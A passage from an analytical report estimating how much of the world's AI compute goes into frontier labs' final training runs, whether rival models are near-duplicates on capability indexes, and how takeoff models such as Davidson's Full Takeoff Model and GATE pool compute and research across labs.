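The table below assumes that all five labs divide their compute as OpenAI did: half to R&D, and about a tenth of that to final runs. (The tenth is OpenAI's 9.6%, rounded.)

| | H100e | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute of the five labs | 6.13 million | 31% | 38% | 51% |
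| Their R&D | 3.06 million | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Their final training runs | 0.31 million | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Final runs outside OpenAI | 0.22 million | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

OpenAI, the largest of the five labs, has 28% of their combined compute, so its rivals account for 72% of the compute used in final training runs. That share doesn't contribute to OpenAI's models, and it amounts to between 1% and 2% of the world's AI compute. The rivals' total R&D uses ten times as much, 11% to 18%, but some of their experiments produce results that OpenAI doesn't have.

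The size of known training runs provides a rough check. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. If it grew at a constant rate, it averaged about 900,000. One twentieth of that (a tenth of half) is 45,000 H100e running for a year, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. This is about twice the illustrative figure for GPT-4.5, which seems reasonable for a year's releases.

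The same check suggests that SpaceXAI divided its compute differently. Its fleet averaged about 370,000 H100e in 2025. On the same assumptions, Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have needed about 53,000 H100s for a year, or 14% of the fleet. If half of SpaceXAI's compute went to R&D, Grok 4 took almost 30% of that half. The true share could be lower, because some of Grok 4's training may have already been done for Grok 3 or taken place in 2024. Still, SpaceXAI may have put as much compute into final runs as OpenAI did, despite having the fewest chips of the five labs.

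### Do other assumptions change the answer?

Final runs may take a larger share of R&D compute than they did at OpenAI in 2024, because reinforcement learning has become a bigger part of training and needs a lot of chip time per FLOP. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5% to 20% for this stage. If final runs took 20% of R&D compute at all five labs, they would account for 3.1% to 5.1% of the world total. At 30%, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4, they would account for 4.6% to 7.7%.

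R&D could also take more than half of a lab's compute, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If all five labs put 66% of their compute into R&D and 30% of that into final runs, those runs would use 6% to 10% of the world's AI compute, which is a deliberately high estimate. The share could just as well have fallen since 2024, as GPT-5's relatively small final run suggests.

Leaving out the Chinese labs makes less difference. Epoch AI covers only American developers so far because it knows that part of the industry better. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's and Z.ai's combined R&D spending would have rented about 20,000 H100e for a year, less than 1% of what the five American labs used for R&D. ByteDance, DeepSeek and others may have far more, but estimates of chip ownership are a poor guide to how much, since they leave out smuggled chips and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

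Suppose, as a generous guess, that the Chinese frontier labs together had a million H100e, about as many as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and split their compute as OpenAI did. Frontier R&D would then use 18% to 30% of world compute, and final runs would use 1.8% to 3.0%. If the Chinese labs instead put as large a share of their R&D compute into final runs as MiniMax did, final runs would use 2.1% to 3.5% of world compute.

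### What has changed since December 2025?

Epoch's estimates for individual labs stop at the end of 2025 and are quickly going out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Its spending over those nine months was already 2.8 times its reported total for 2025. Its number of chips has probably grown less than its spending, because it got about $5 billion of the third quarter's capacity through short-term deals, which cost more.

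The world's stock of chips is also growing, roughly tripling each year by Epoch's estimate, so spending on this scale doesn't necessarily give the five labs a much larger share. A lab can also grow by taking over another lab's compute, which leaves the five labs' total unchanged. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e, or nearly half of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

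## Are the rival models close enough to count as duplicates?

A training run is a duplicate to the extent that, had it not happened, the best available ability on every important task would be the same. To apply this test to a task, compare the best score any available model gets with the best score once the run's own model is left out:

gain from the run = best score with its model − best score without it

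Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on drafting contracts, while model B scores 78 and 65. B's run is a duplicate for coding, because the best score would still be 80 without it, but it raises the best score on contracts from 60 to 65.

The test leaves out one run at a time, so counting the duplicates it finds can overstate how many runs are redundant. If five labs release equal models on the same day, leaving out any one of them changes nothing, so all five runs count as duplicates. But leaving out all five would set users back to the previous generation, so only four of the five, in any combination, are redundant.

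### How close are the leading models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals a little under a month of progress.

The table shows the best model each of eight labs had released by 2 August 2026. The last column is calculated from Epoch's scores by dividing each model's gap to the leader by 14 points a year.

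| Lab | Best model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 6.7 |
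| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | 7.0 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | 7.4 |

On a single index, models below the top add nothing by definition, so the test measures only the leader's margin. Without Fable 5, the best score in early August would have been 0.8 points lower, which is about three weeks of progress and well within the error. An earlier set of Epoch AI estimates put the two leaders in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. Either company could have skipped its run that summer without measurably lowering the frontier on this index.

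The gaps further down partly reflect release dates. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than five months old in August. When it came out, it was only 1.6 points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

The margin at the top was larger in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate, so Fable 5.2 was not a duplicate when it was released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

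A second broad index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, had the same leader that month but a different rival close behind. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google had gone from almost seven months behind on one index to near the top of another in just over three months.

### How often does the lead change hands?

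GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model was replacing another. Epoch AI's table of record holders shows nine changes between companies. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, or 80% of the time. Anthropic led for 40 days and then 84 days in 2024, and Google led for 16 days and then 23 days in 2025.

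These dates can be used to apply the test roughly to whole companies. If neither Anthropic nor Google had trained anything, the best score would have been lower on 163 of the 831 days, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. OpenAI's runs added more. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the best model from any other company was 7.5 points behind. DeepSeek-R1 cut that gap to three points within five weeks.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI would have released the same models on the same dates without competition, which is doubtful. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring only 0.3 points higher, and the intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely.

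### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent record holder that was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

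That standard is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at 14 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks and leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

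Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI puts the smallest gap at four months and the largest at 14.

On the index, open-weight runs have added nothing to the frontier in this period. But the test is about the best *available* ability, and some people can't use the best model. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, but OpenAI gave it only to approved customers, PYMNTS reports. For everyone else, a weaker model may be the best available. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 set no overall record, but its release gave attackers an ability they could not get from a model restricted to vetted customers.

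### What can a single score hide?

The ECI works somewhat like an IQ test. It assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. An S-shaped curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

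The general score is an average across skills, so it obscures differences between them. In Epoch AI's example, a model matches a typical 160-scoring model in mathematics but does less well elsewhere, so its general score is 155. A highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be the best in its field. Epoch's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are therefore better than the general score for judging whether rival models are duplicates.

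Small gaps also depend on the statistical method. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the index that allows direct comparisons between two models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, leaving a 28% chance that the order is wrong. The curve used in this kind of index never quite reaches 100%, so perfect scores have to be trimmed slightly first. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the new version is sensitive to how Epoch trims them.

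The order of the leading models changes from one benchmark to another. Fable 5.2 was ahead on both broad indexes, but Gemini 4 Carbon beat it by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench. Anthropic published this comparison itself, as reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so Google didn't choose the test to flatter its own model. If no other model scored above 51.4%, Carbon's run raised the best score on that benchmark by 2.5 percentage points.

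Users notice differences that benchmarks may miss. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one person's opinion, but it shows how a model that is no longer at the top can still be the best one for a particular user.

### Do models from different labs make the same mistakes?

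Having several rival models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of benchmark results, this happened 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

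Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that the errors of the labs' models are becoming more alike as the models improve. Part of this may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are nearly right and any capable model is more likely to choose those.

The measure is only indirect evidence of duplication because it leaves out the questions that matter most for the test, those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, including 75 that both get right. Together they can answer 85. They might give the same wrong answer to nine of the remaining 15, which is 60% agreement, or to all 15. In both cases the second model adds five correct answers.

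*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different companies give strikingly similar responses to requests with no single right answer. In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their responses seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and none of the results fit the two-group description. They also object to using the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained under a more demanding comparison, but much of the original effect came from the models having answered the same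 prompt. Changing the prompt also made the responses more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Even strong evidence that the models give similar answers would not settle whether they are duplicates. Two models can write in the same style when only one of them can solve a hard problem, or write in different styles and have exactly the same limits.

### Is a second model worth its own run?

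There is a reasonable case against calling these runs duplicates. AutomationBench shows that the models have different strengths, and their prices also differ. According to TecAdmin, the standard price of Gemini 4 Carbon is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5.2, so someone with a fixed budget could give Carbon twice as much work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that some labs may have different goals, with Chinese developers perhaps aiming for cheap models over the most capable ones.

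A rival's run can also be an independent check on a training method. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months. This showed that the approach did not depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's data or code. It also showed that the method could work with much less compute. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

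These gains are real, but most are small compared with the cost of a frontier run. In the ECI data up to early June 2026, the largest lead Google or Anthropic held over OpenAI was 2.8 points, or about two and a half months of progress, and it lasted 23 days. DeepSeek's check on reasoning took a tenth of the compute, so a lab doesn't need to match the leader's largest run to find out whether a method works. Lower prices help customers a great deal but don't make the best model more capable.

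Forecasters predicting the best model's ability can therefore fairly treat most of the rivals' final runs as near-duplicates. This approximation poorly describes the runs' value to customers, and it fits some periods better than others, since a five-point lead like Fable 5.2's is too large to ignore.

### What if an equal run finishes three months later?

Suppose lab A finishes a model in January and lab B finishes an equally capable one in April. B's run is a complete duplicate because it doesn't raise the best available capability. B's model is probably behind the frontier by then, since the frontier advances about 3.5 ECI points in three months. Of the 17 models that led the ECI after GPT-4, only o1 and o1-mini stayed at the top for more than three months.

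A's run also looks less impressive given B's. Without A, the same ability would have arrived in April, so A brought it forward by three months. In a takeoff model, that is a slightly earlier date.

B's run could still matter if A kept its model for internal use or withdrew it, because B's would then be the best model available to the public. The run may also keep B in a position to lead later, so a single late run can be a duplicate even when the series it belongs to is not. Google, for example, was well behind on the ECI in August 2026 and might not have been able to build Gemini 4 Carbon if it had stopped training large models in the spring.

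This is less true of a lab that only copies. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that knew how to reproduce a rival's innovations as soon as they came out would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. If it never found anything new itself, each of its runs would reach a level another lab had already passed.

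## How do takeoff models get from world compute to frontier compute?

If most of the rivals' final runs add little to the best model, a takeoff model needs to exclude them. Some takeoff models treat all the world's training compute as a single run. Others multiply the world total by the fraction that goes into the largest run. The rest count only one leading company's chips.

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI compute in a year, and five labs use 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 of them for their final runs. A model that treats the five runs as one puts the largest run at 100 units. A model that multiplies world compute by 4% gets the correct figure of 40.

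If the four rivals buy new chips and double their runs while the leader does nothing, the pooled figure rises to 160 and the world total to 1,060, but the largest run is still 40. A fraction of 4% now gives 42.4 units, which is slightly too many, so the modeller would have to lower the fraction to 3.8%. Pooling therefore always overstates the largest run when more than one lab is training. Scaling by a fraction overstates it only if the fraction is too high, and understates it if the fraction is too low.

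### How does the Full Takeoff Model estimate the largest run?

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation behind Davidson's 2023 estimate of a three-year takeoff. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its core equations, which describe the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation covers the whole world and combines labour, capital and effective compute. But the model has only one "biggest training run", whose size determines how many tasks AI can do.

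The model calculates the spending on that run as:

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × fraction of world compute used in the largest run

The full *Takeoff speeds report* makes clear that the last term is the fraction for one training run, so the model doesn't add the rivals' final runs to the leader's. A caption in Davidson's summary shortens the term to the fraction "on training", which would include every lab's runs.

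The run's effective compute is this spending multiplied by the chips' performance per dollar and by the quality of the software. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so the rates of the four quantities can be added together. A continuous rate of 110%, for example, means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, in a year.

In Davidson's model, spending on compute grows faster once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. His best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He expects world spending on compute to then grow by 22% a year, based on weak evidence such as how long it takes to build a chip factory and how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War.

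The fraction grows much faster, though Davidson's figures for it don't quite agree. His summary says that it roughly triples each year but gives the growth rate as 72%, which is only a doubling (e^0.72 = 2.05). The *Takeoff speeds report* has a similar mismatch. He first guesses that the fraction will grow tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%, then uses 75% when he adds up the growth in spending. With the lower rate and his other estimates, effective compute in the largest run initially grows by:

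22% (world spending) + 75% (fraction) + 25% (performance per dollar) + 31% (software) = 153% a year

At that rate it grows tenfold about every 18 months. If the fraction grew at 110%, the total growth rate would be 188%, or tenfold about every 15 months.

The fraction soon reaches a maximum, so the choice between these growth rates only affects when it gets there. Davidson thinks the realistic maximum is about 10% of a year's world compute, for instance 30% of the world's chips for four months (0.3 × 4/12).

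### How much room does the fraction have to grow?

When Davidson built the model, the largest known training run used about 0.01% of the yearly capacity of the world's graphics cards. An estimate he commissioned put that capacity at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP if the cards ran non-stop, and the largest known run in mid-2022, Google's PaLM, used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The fraction could therefore grow a thousandfold before reaching 10%, or ten thousandfold if the world total also included the slower processors in phones and other devices.

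He expected most of this room to disappear by 2030. If spending on the largest run rose 400-fold while higher spending increased the world's compute fivefold, the run's share of that compute would rise 80-fold. That would leave room for roughly 10- to 100-fold growth.

Epoch's newer figures allow a rough update, though it is not Davidson's own. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the stock roughly triples each year, so about 9 million were running in mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out. At full speed, those 9 million could do about 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP in a year (9 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds). Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 0.2% of this, so the fraction could still grow about 50-fold before reaching Davidson's limit. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the 2022 total included gaming graphics cards.

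The room that remains strongly affects the speed of takeoff. Davidson's best guess for the gap in effective compute, a factor of 10,000, amounts to four tenfold increases. If a rising fraction supplies one of them and the other sources supply 0.4 a year, the remaining three take about eight years. With no rise in the fraction, all four would take ten years. (Both figures leave out the speed-up from AI doing research.)

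If the gap is only a factor of 100, using a larger fraction of the world's chips might cover most of it on its own. Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the model, that this plays a central role in takeoffs of less than a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one big actor buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chip maker TSMC and makes its next run 100 times as large as any before.

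Rivals ought to matter most in the step from world compute to frontier compute, because they want the same chips. OpenAI had the most chips of any lab at the end of 2025, but they were only 11% to 15% of those running worldwide (1.74 million of 12 to 16 million H100e). If it had used all of them for a four-month training run, the run would have used 3.6% to 4.8% of a year's world compute. To reach 10%, OpenAI would have needed two to three times its share of the world's chips, or a run lasting most of a year.

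A 10% limit therefore makes sense if one lab pulls well ahead or several combine their chips, but it is too high if the frontier stays divided among competing labs as it was in 2025. A modeller who expects the division to continue can set a lower limit without changing the model's structure.

### Where does the Full Takeoff Model still pool compute?

The model treats software research as pooled worldwide. It has a single number for the quality of training software, and any improvement immediately makes the largest run more efficient. In effect, it assumes complete spillover, meaning every useful result one lab finds reaches the leader at once.

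In the simplest version of the model, the research done each year is:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of people doing software research, C is the effective compute running AI systems that do it, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The amount of research depends only on L when f is 0, and doubles when C doubles if f is 1. The full model also includes bottlenecks and a share of tasks reserved for experiments, which need physical compute however good the software is.

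L and C are both world totals. The model starts L at 1.6 million people in 2022, which is the world's population multiplied by the 0.02% of world output that Davidson thinks goes to software research. He says the true number is 10 to 100 times lower, but that this hardly affects the results because the size of the training run nearly always limits automation first.

For C, the model uses a share of the world's effective compute that rises quickly after the wake-up, to a limit of about 10% in the full report and about 20% in the summary. A single lab with OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 could not have supplied 20% even if it had stopped training models and serving users. The 20% figure makes sense only for several labs combined, or for one lab much more dominant than any today.

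The *Takeoff speeds report* also includes a calculation that more closely describes one developer. In this scenario, the developer trains an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, using 10^32 FLOP of effective compute over four months, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run copies of the AI as researchers. The training run used about 10^25 FLOP per second, so a tenth of the chips would provide 10^24. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, those chips could run 100 million copies. Davidson estimates that software would then double in about a month.

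If that run had used 30% of the world's chips, as in Davidson's example for the 10% limit, a tenth of them would be 3% of the world total. The simulation's limit of 10% to 20% is about three to seven times as much, so the answer depends heavily on whether the researchers belong to one developer or to the whole industry. The simulation isn't necessarily wrong by that factor, since Davidson calls his assumptions here conservative and a lab could use more than a tenth of its chips for research.

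The model's parallelisation penalty partly corrects for this by making doubled research effort produce less than doubled progress. In his forum post, Davidson gives duplicated effort as one reason for such a penalty. But the penalty depends only on the total amount of research, so it is the same for one lab with 10,000 researchers as for ten labs with 1,000 each that keep their results secret.

Fitting the model to past data provides another correction. Davidson estimates the return to software research by comparing growth in research input with growth in algorithmic efficiency. In computer vision, research input, measured by the number of people publishing papers, grew by about 20% a year, while the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew by 52%. Each doubling of research input therefore corresponded to about 2.5 doublings of efficiency (52 / 20 = 2.6, which he rounds down). He halves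 this to 1.25 because he expects progress on more general AI to be slower.

The researchers in these data worked for many organisations and must sometimes have repeated each other's work. If a constant share of research is duplicated, say 40%, useful research grows as fast as total research, so the estimated return already accounts for the duplication. This no longer holds if the share changes, for example because labs stop publishing.

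Pooling hardware research is less of a problem. A better chip design from Nvidia can benefit every lab that buys the chips, although other labs use Google's and Amazon's chips mainly through those companies' cloud services. Pooling inference compute is also reasonable.

The parts of the *Takeoff speeds report* on spending and automation treat rival developers mainly as something takeoff affects. Davidson argues, for instance, that a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread, which would leave fewer developers that matter. His summary's list of limitations doesn't mention competing developers. The closest entry is that the model leaves out actors' incentives to invest and uses "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes after the wake-up.

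### How does GATE define training compute?

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the world economy, uses Davidson's idea of a gap in effective compute but not his fraction. In the model, a single "social planner" decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips and research. The planner also divides effective compute between training and inference to maximize the value of consumption over time.

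All the compute that the planner gives to training goes into one run:

growth of the largest training run = effective compute allocated to training

Suppose the largest training run so far used 1 unit of compute, and five labs each do a 1-unit run the next year. The largest real run is still 1 unit, but the largest run in *GATE* is now 6 units, because *GATE* pools all the compute without scaling the total down by any fraction.

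The 6 units include the earlier run as well as the new ones, so the model also pools compute over time. The paper's justification is that training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent additions make up most of the total, and that developers now train models in many overlapping stages. Pooling over time is reasonable while growth is fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for 80% of everything used so far (1 − 1/5). If it only doubles each year, the latest year accounts for half, and the accumulated total is twice that year's training compute even with a single developer.

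Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, points out that it doesn't discuss how compute is divided among experiments, training and inference. He also found it unclear how the model accounts for more capable AI speeding up research. In *GATE*, research spending improves software, with no separate terms for human or AI researchers, and compute is used only for training and inference. A user who counts all of a lab's R&D compute as training would therefore count experiments as part of the largest run. Final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, so this could be a bigger mistake than combining several labs.

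The overstatement has a limited effect on automation because the model uses the logarithm of compute. Automation starts to rise from its initial level at some amount of compute, C_start, and is complete at a larger amount, T. Between them, the fraction of tasks that AI can automate is:

f = f_initial + (1 − f_initial) × log(C / C_start) / log(T / C_start)

If T is 10,000 times C_start, as in Davidson's best guess, doubling C automates another 7.5% of the tasks that AI couldn't do initially (log 2 / log 10,000). Using a pooled total twice the size of the largest actual run would therefore overstate automation by that much at any given date. If T is only 100 times C_start, the same error would overstate it by 15% of those tasks.

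The model accounts for longer thinking by multiplying training compute by a factor for extra inference. A run of 10^30 FLOP can therefore match the abilities of one ten times as large if the AI uses 100 times as much compute on a hard task. If the training total is twice what it should be, the result after this adjustment is also twice what it should be.

### Could a GATE user correct for rival labs?

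Epoch chose a single planner to avoid "making potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". It leaves other structures, including different markets for effective compute and for ideas, to later work. Using one planner is a sensible way to keep the simulation manageable, but a planner would never train the same AI model twice. The simulation therefore describes a world with one developer, or a world where all developers cooperate fully.

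An optional setting makes the planner "myopic", so it undervalues research and invests too little in it, as companies do when others get part of the benefit. This captures one effect of having many companies, but the remaining training compute still goes into a single run.

A user could make a rough correction by raising T, the compute required for full automation. If the ratio of T to C_start stays the same, f depends only on the ratio of C to T, so doubling both thresholds has the same effect on f as halving C. Someone who thinks the leader's run uses half of the world's training compute could therefore double both thresholds. The result would still be inexact because the planner would change its investments in response, and because the correction would stay fixed even if one lab pulled ahead.

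*GATE* also assumes that society can copy a trained model freely, so all of the world's inference compute can run the best one. Real labs keep their best models' weights private, but they sell access through their own services and cloud companies. This assumption is therefore more realistic than that of a single training run, except when a lab keeps a model to itself.

### What changes when each company has its own compute?

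The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assigns chips to named actors. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold, because the world's compute grows tenfold and the company's share grows fourfold. The world total includes rivals' chips, but the leader's compute does not.

This calculation also separates two things that Davidson's fraction combines:

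fraction of world compute in the largest run = leading lab's share of world compute × share of the lab's compute in that run

With 11% of the world's running chips and about 5% of its own compute in final runs, OpenAI would have used roughly 0.5% of the world's compute for all its final runs. The 5% assumes that OpenAI's 2025 compute split resembled the estimates for R&D in 2025 and final runs in 2024. OpenAI's fraction of world compute in final runs could triple because it got three times as large a share of the world's chips, or because it put 15% of its existing compute into final runs. The two cases look identical in the Full Takeoff Model, but only the first leaves a smaller share of chips for everyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

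Pooling can also make growth look too slow, even though it makes the largest run look too big. Assuming that the leader's compute grows in line with the world's gives a tenfold increase, a quarter of what the forecast projects. This could matter more for takeoff speed than the starting level does, because takeoff speed in these models is the time it takes to get from one level of effective compute to another.

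A growing share of world compute can't sustain this growth for long, however. A company with 5% of the world's chips would have 20% after its share quadrupled and 80% after it quadrupled again. Rivals also can't all grow this way at once. The five labs with the most chips together used between 38% and 51% of running AI compute at the end of 2025, so their shares couldn't even all triple from there.

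### What do models of a single leading project assume about rivals?

The AI Futures Model, a later model from the same group, also follows a leading project. Forethought, a research organisation, does the same in its models of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates even without more chips. Counting only one project's compute keeps rivals' training runs out of the total. Rivals' research is harder to account for, because the leader can learn from it without owning their chips.

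Software progress accelerates on its own if software efficiency more than doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses r for the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of research, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total and r is 1.25. Software becomes 2.4 times as efficient (2^1.25), so the same chips can run 2,400 researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work but takes only about 10 months (2,000 / 2,400 of a year). If r were 0.75, the chips could run only about 1,700 researchers and the next doubling would take 14 months, so progress would slow down, as it does whenever r is below 1.

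Davidson estimated r from the research of a whole field, so applying it to one lab's research can make the lab look more productive than it is. Suppose the leading lab has done a quarter of all useful research so far and has learned the results of the rest. If it doubles its own total while its rivals do no more research, the field's total rises by only 25%. With r at 1.25, software efficiency rises by about 32% (1.25^1.25 = 1.32), compared with 138% if the leading lab had done all the research itself.

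This error matters most early on, when the leader is just starting to pull ahead, and shrinks as automation increases. Once the leader's AI researchers have done far more work than everyone else ever did, doubling the leader's total nearly doubles the field's, and r works as intended.

Leaving rivals out causes the opposite error. If they keep making discoveries that the leader can use, the leader's software improves faster than it would from its own research alone. A modeller could represent these discoveries as a steady background rate of progress, but that rate would be too low if the rivals were automating their research too.

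A leading-project model is therefore safer than a pooled one for estimating the compute behind the best AI model, but not necessarily for estimating how fast the leading project's software improves. The question for the AI Futures Model and Forethought's models is whether they base their assumed return to research on one lab's record or the whole field's.

The table compares the models' treatment of the largest run and of research.

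| Model | Compute behind the largest run | Treatment of software research | What corrects for rivals | Overstates the largest run by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | World compute × a fraction that rises to about 10% | Pools the world's researchers and up to 10–20% of its effective compute | The fraction for the largest run; the parallelisation penalty and past data for research | No, but the 10% limit may be too high for a divided frontier |
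| *GATE* | All the world's training compute, accumulated over time | Pools the world's spending on research | Nothing for training; the optional "myopic" planner only reduces investment in research | Yes |
| *AI 2027* compute forecast | Part of the leading company's own compute | Keeps each company's compute separate | The company's share of world compute | No |
| AI Futures Model and Forethought's models | Part of the leading project's own compute | Follows the leading project's research | Rivals' chips are left out; the effect of their research depends on the data behind the assumed returns | No |

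## By how much does pooling overstate the compute behind the best model?

At the end of 2025, the final training runs of the five labs with the most chips together used about 3.5 times as much compute as the leading lab's own, so pooling them overstates the compute behind the best model by that factor. Treating all the world's AI compute as one run overstates it by a factor of about 180, but most of that gap isn't due to rivalry between labs. Both factors are this report's rough calculations from published figures.

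### How much of the world's compute reaches the leader's final runs?

The calculation starts with the 16 million H100e that were probably running in December 2025. Each step subtracts compute that did not go into the leading lab's final runs. OpenAI stands in for the leading lab because it had the most chips by Epoch AI's median estimates.

| What the step removes | Divide by | H100e left | Share of world compute |
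|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 16 million | 100% |
| Chips outside the five labs | 2.6 | 6.13 million | 38% |
| Chips of the leader's four rivals | 3.5 | 1.74 million | 11% |
| The leader's inference | 2 | 0.87 million | 5.4% |
| The leader's R&D other than final runs | 10 | 0.087 million | 0.5% |

Multiplying the four factors gives the whole gap:

2.6 × 3.5 × 2 × 10 = 182, or about 180

The largest factor comes from OpenAI's own experiments and unreleased models, which would exist even without rivals. On a log scale, the split between rival labs accounts for about a quarter of the gap (log 3.5 / log 182 = 0.24).

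The size of the overstatement depends on what the forecaster pools. Pooling the five labs' final runs overstates the compute behind the leader's run by a factor of 3.5, if all five divide their compute as OpenAI did. Counting all of their R&D compute as training raises the factor to 35, adding their inference compute raises it to 70, and adding everyone else's chips raises it to 180.

The last row of the table covers all of OpenAI's final runs, and a lab usually trains more than one model a year. If the largest run took half of that compute, the world total would be about 360 times as large as that run. The pooling ratio would still be 3.5 if each rival's largest run also took half of the compute for its final runs.

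### Does a known training run fit this result?

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest run with a published estimate. To compare it with the world's compute, the chips have to be converted into FLOP:

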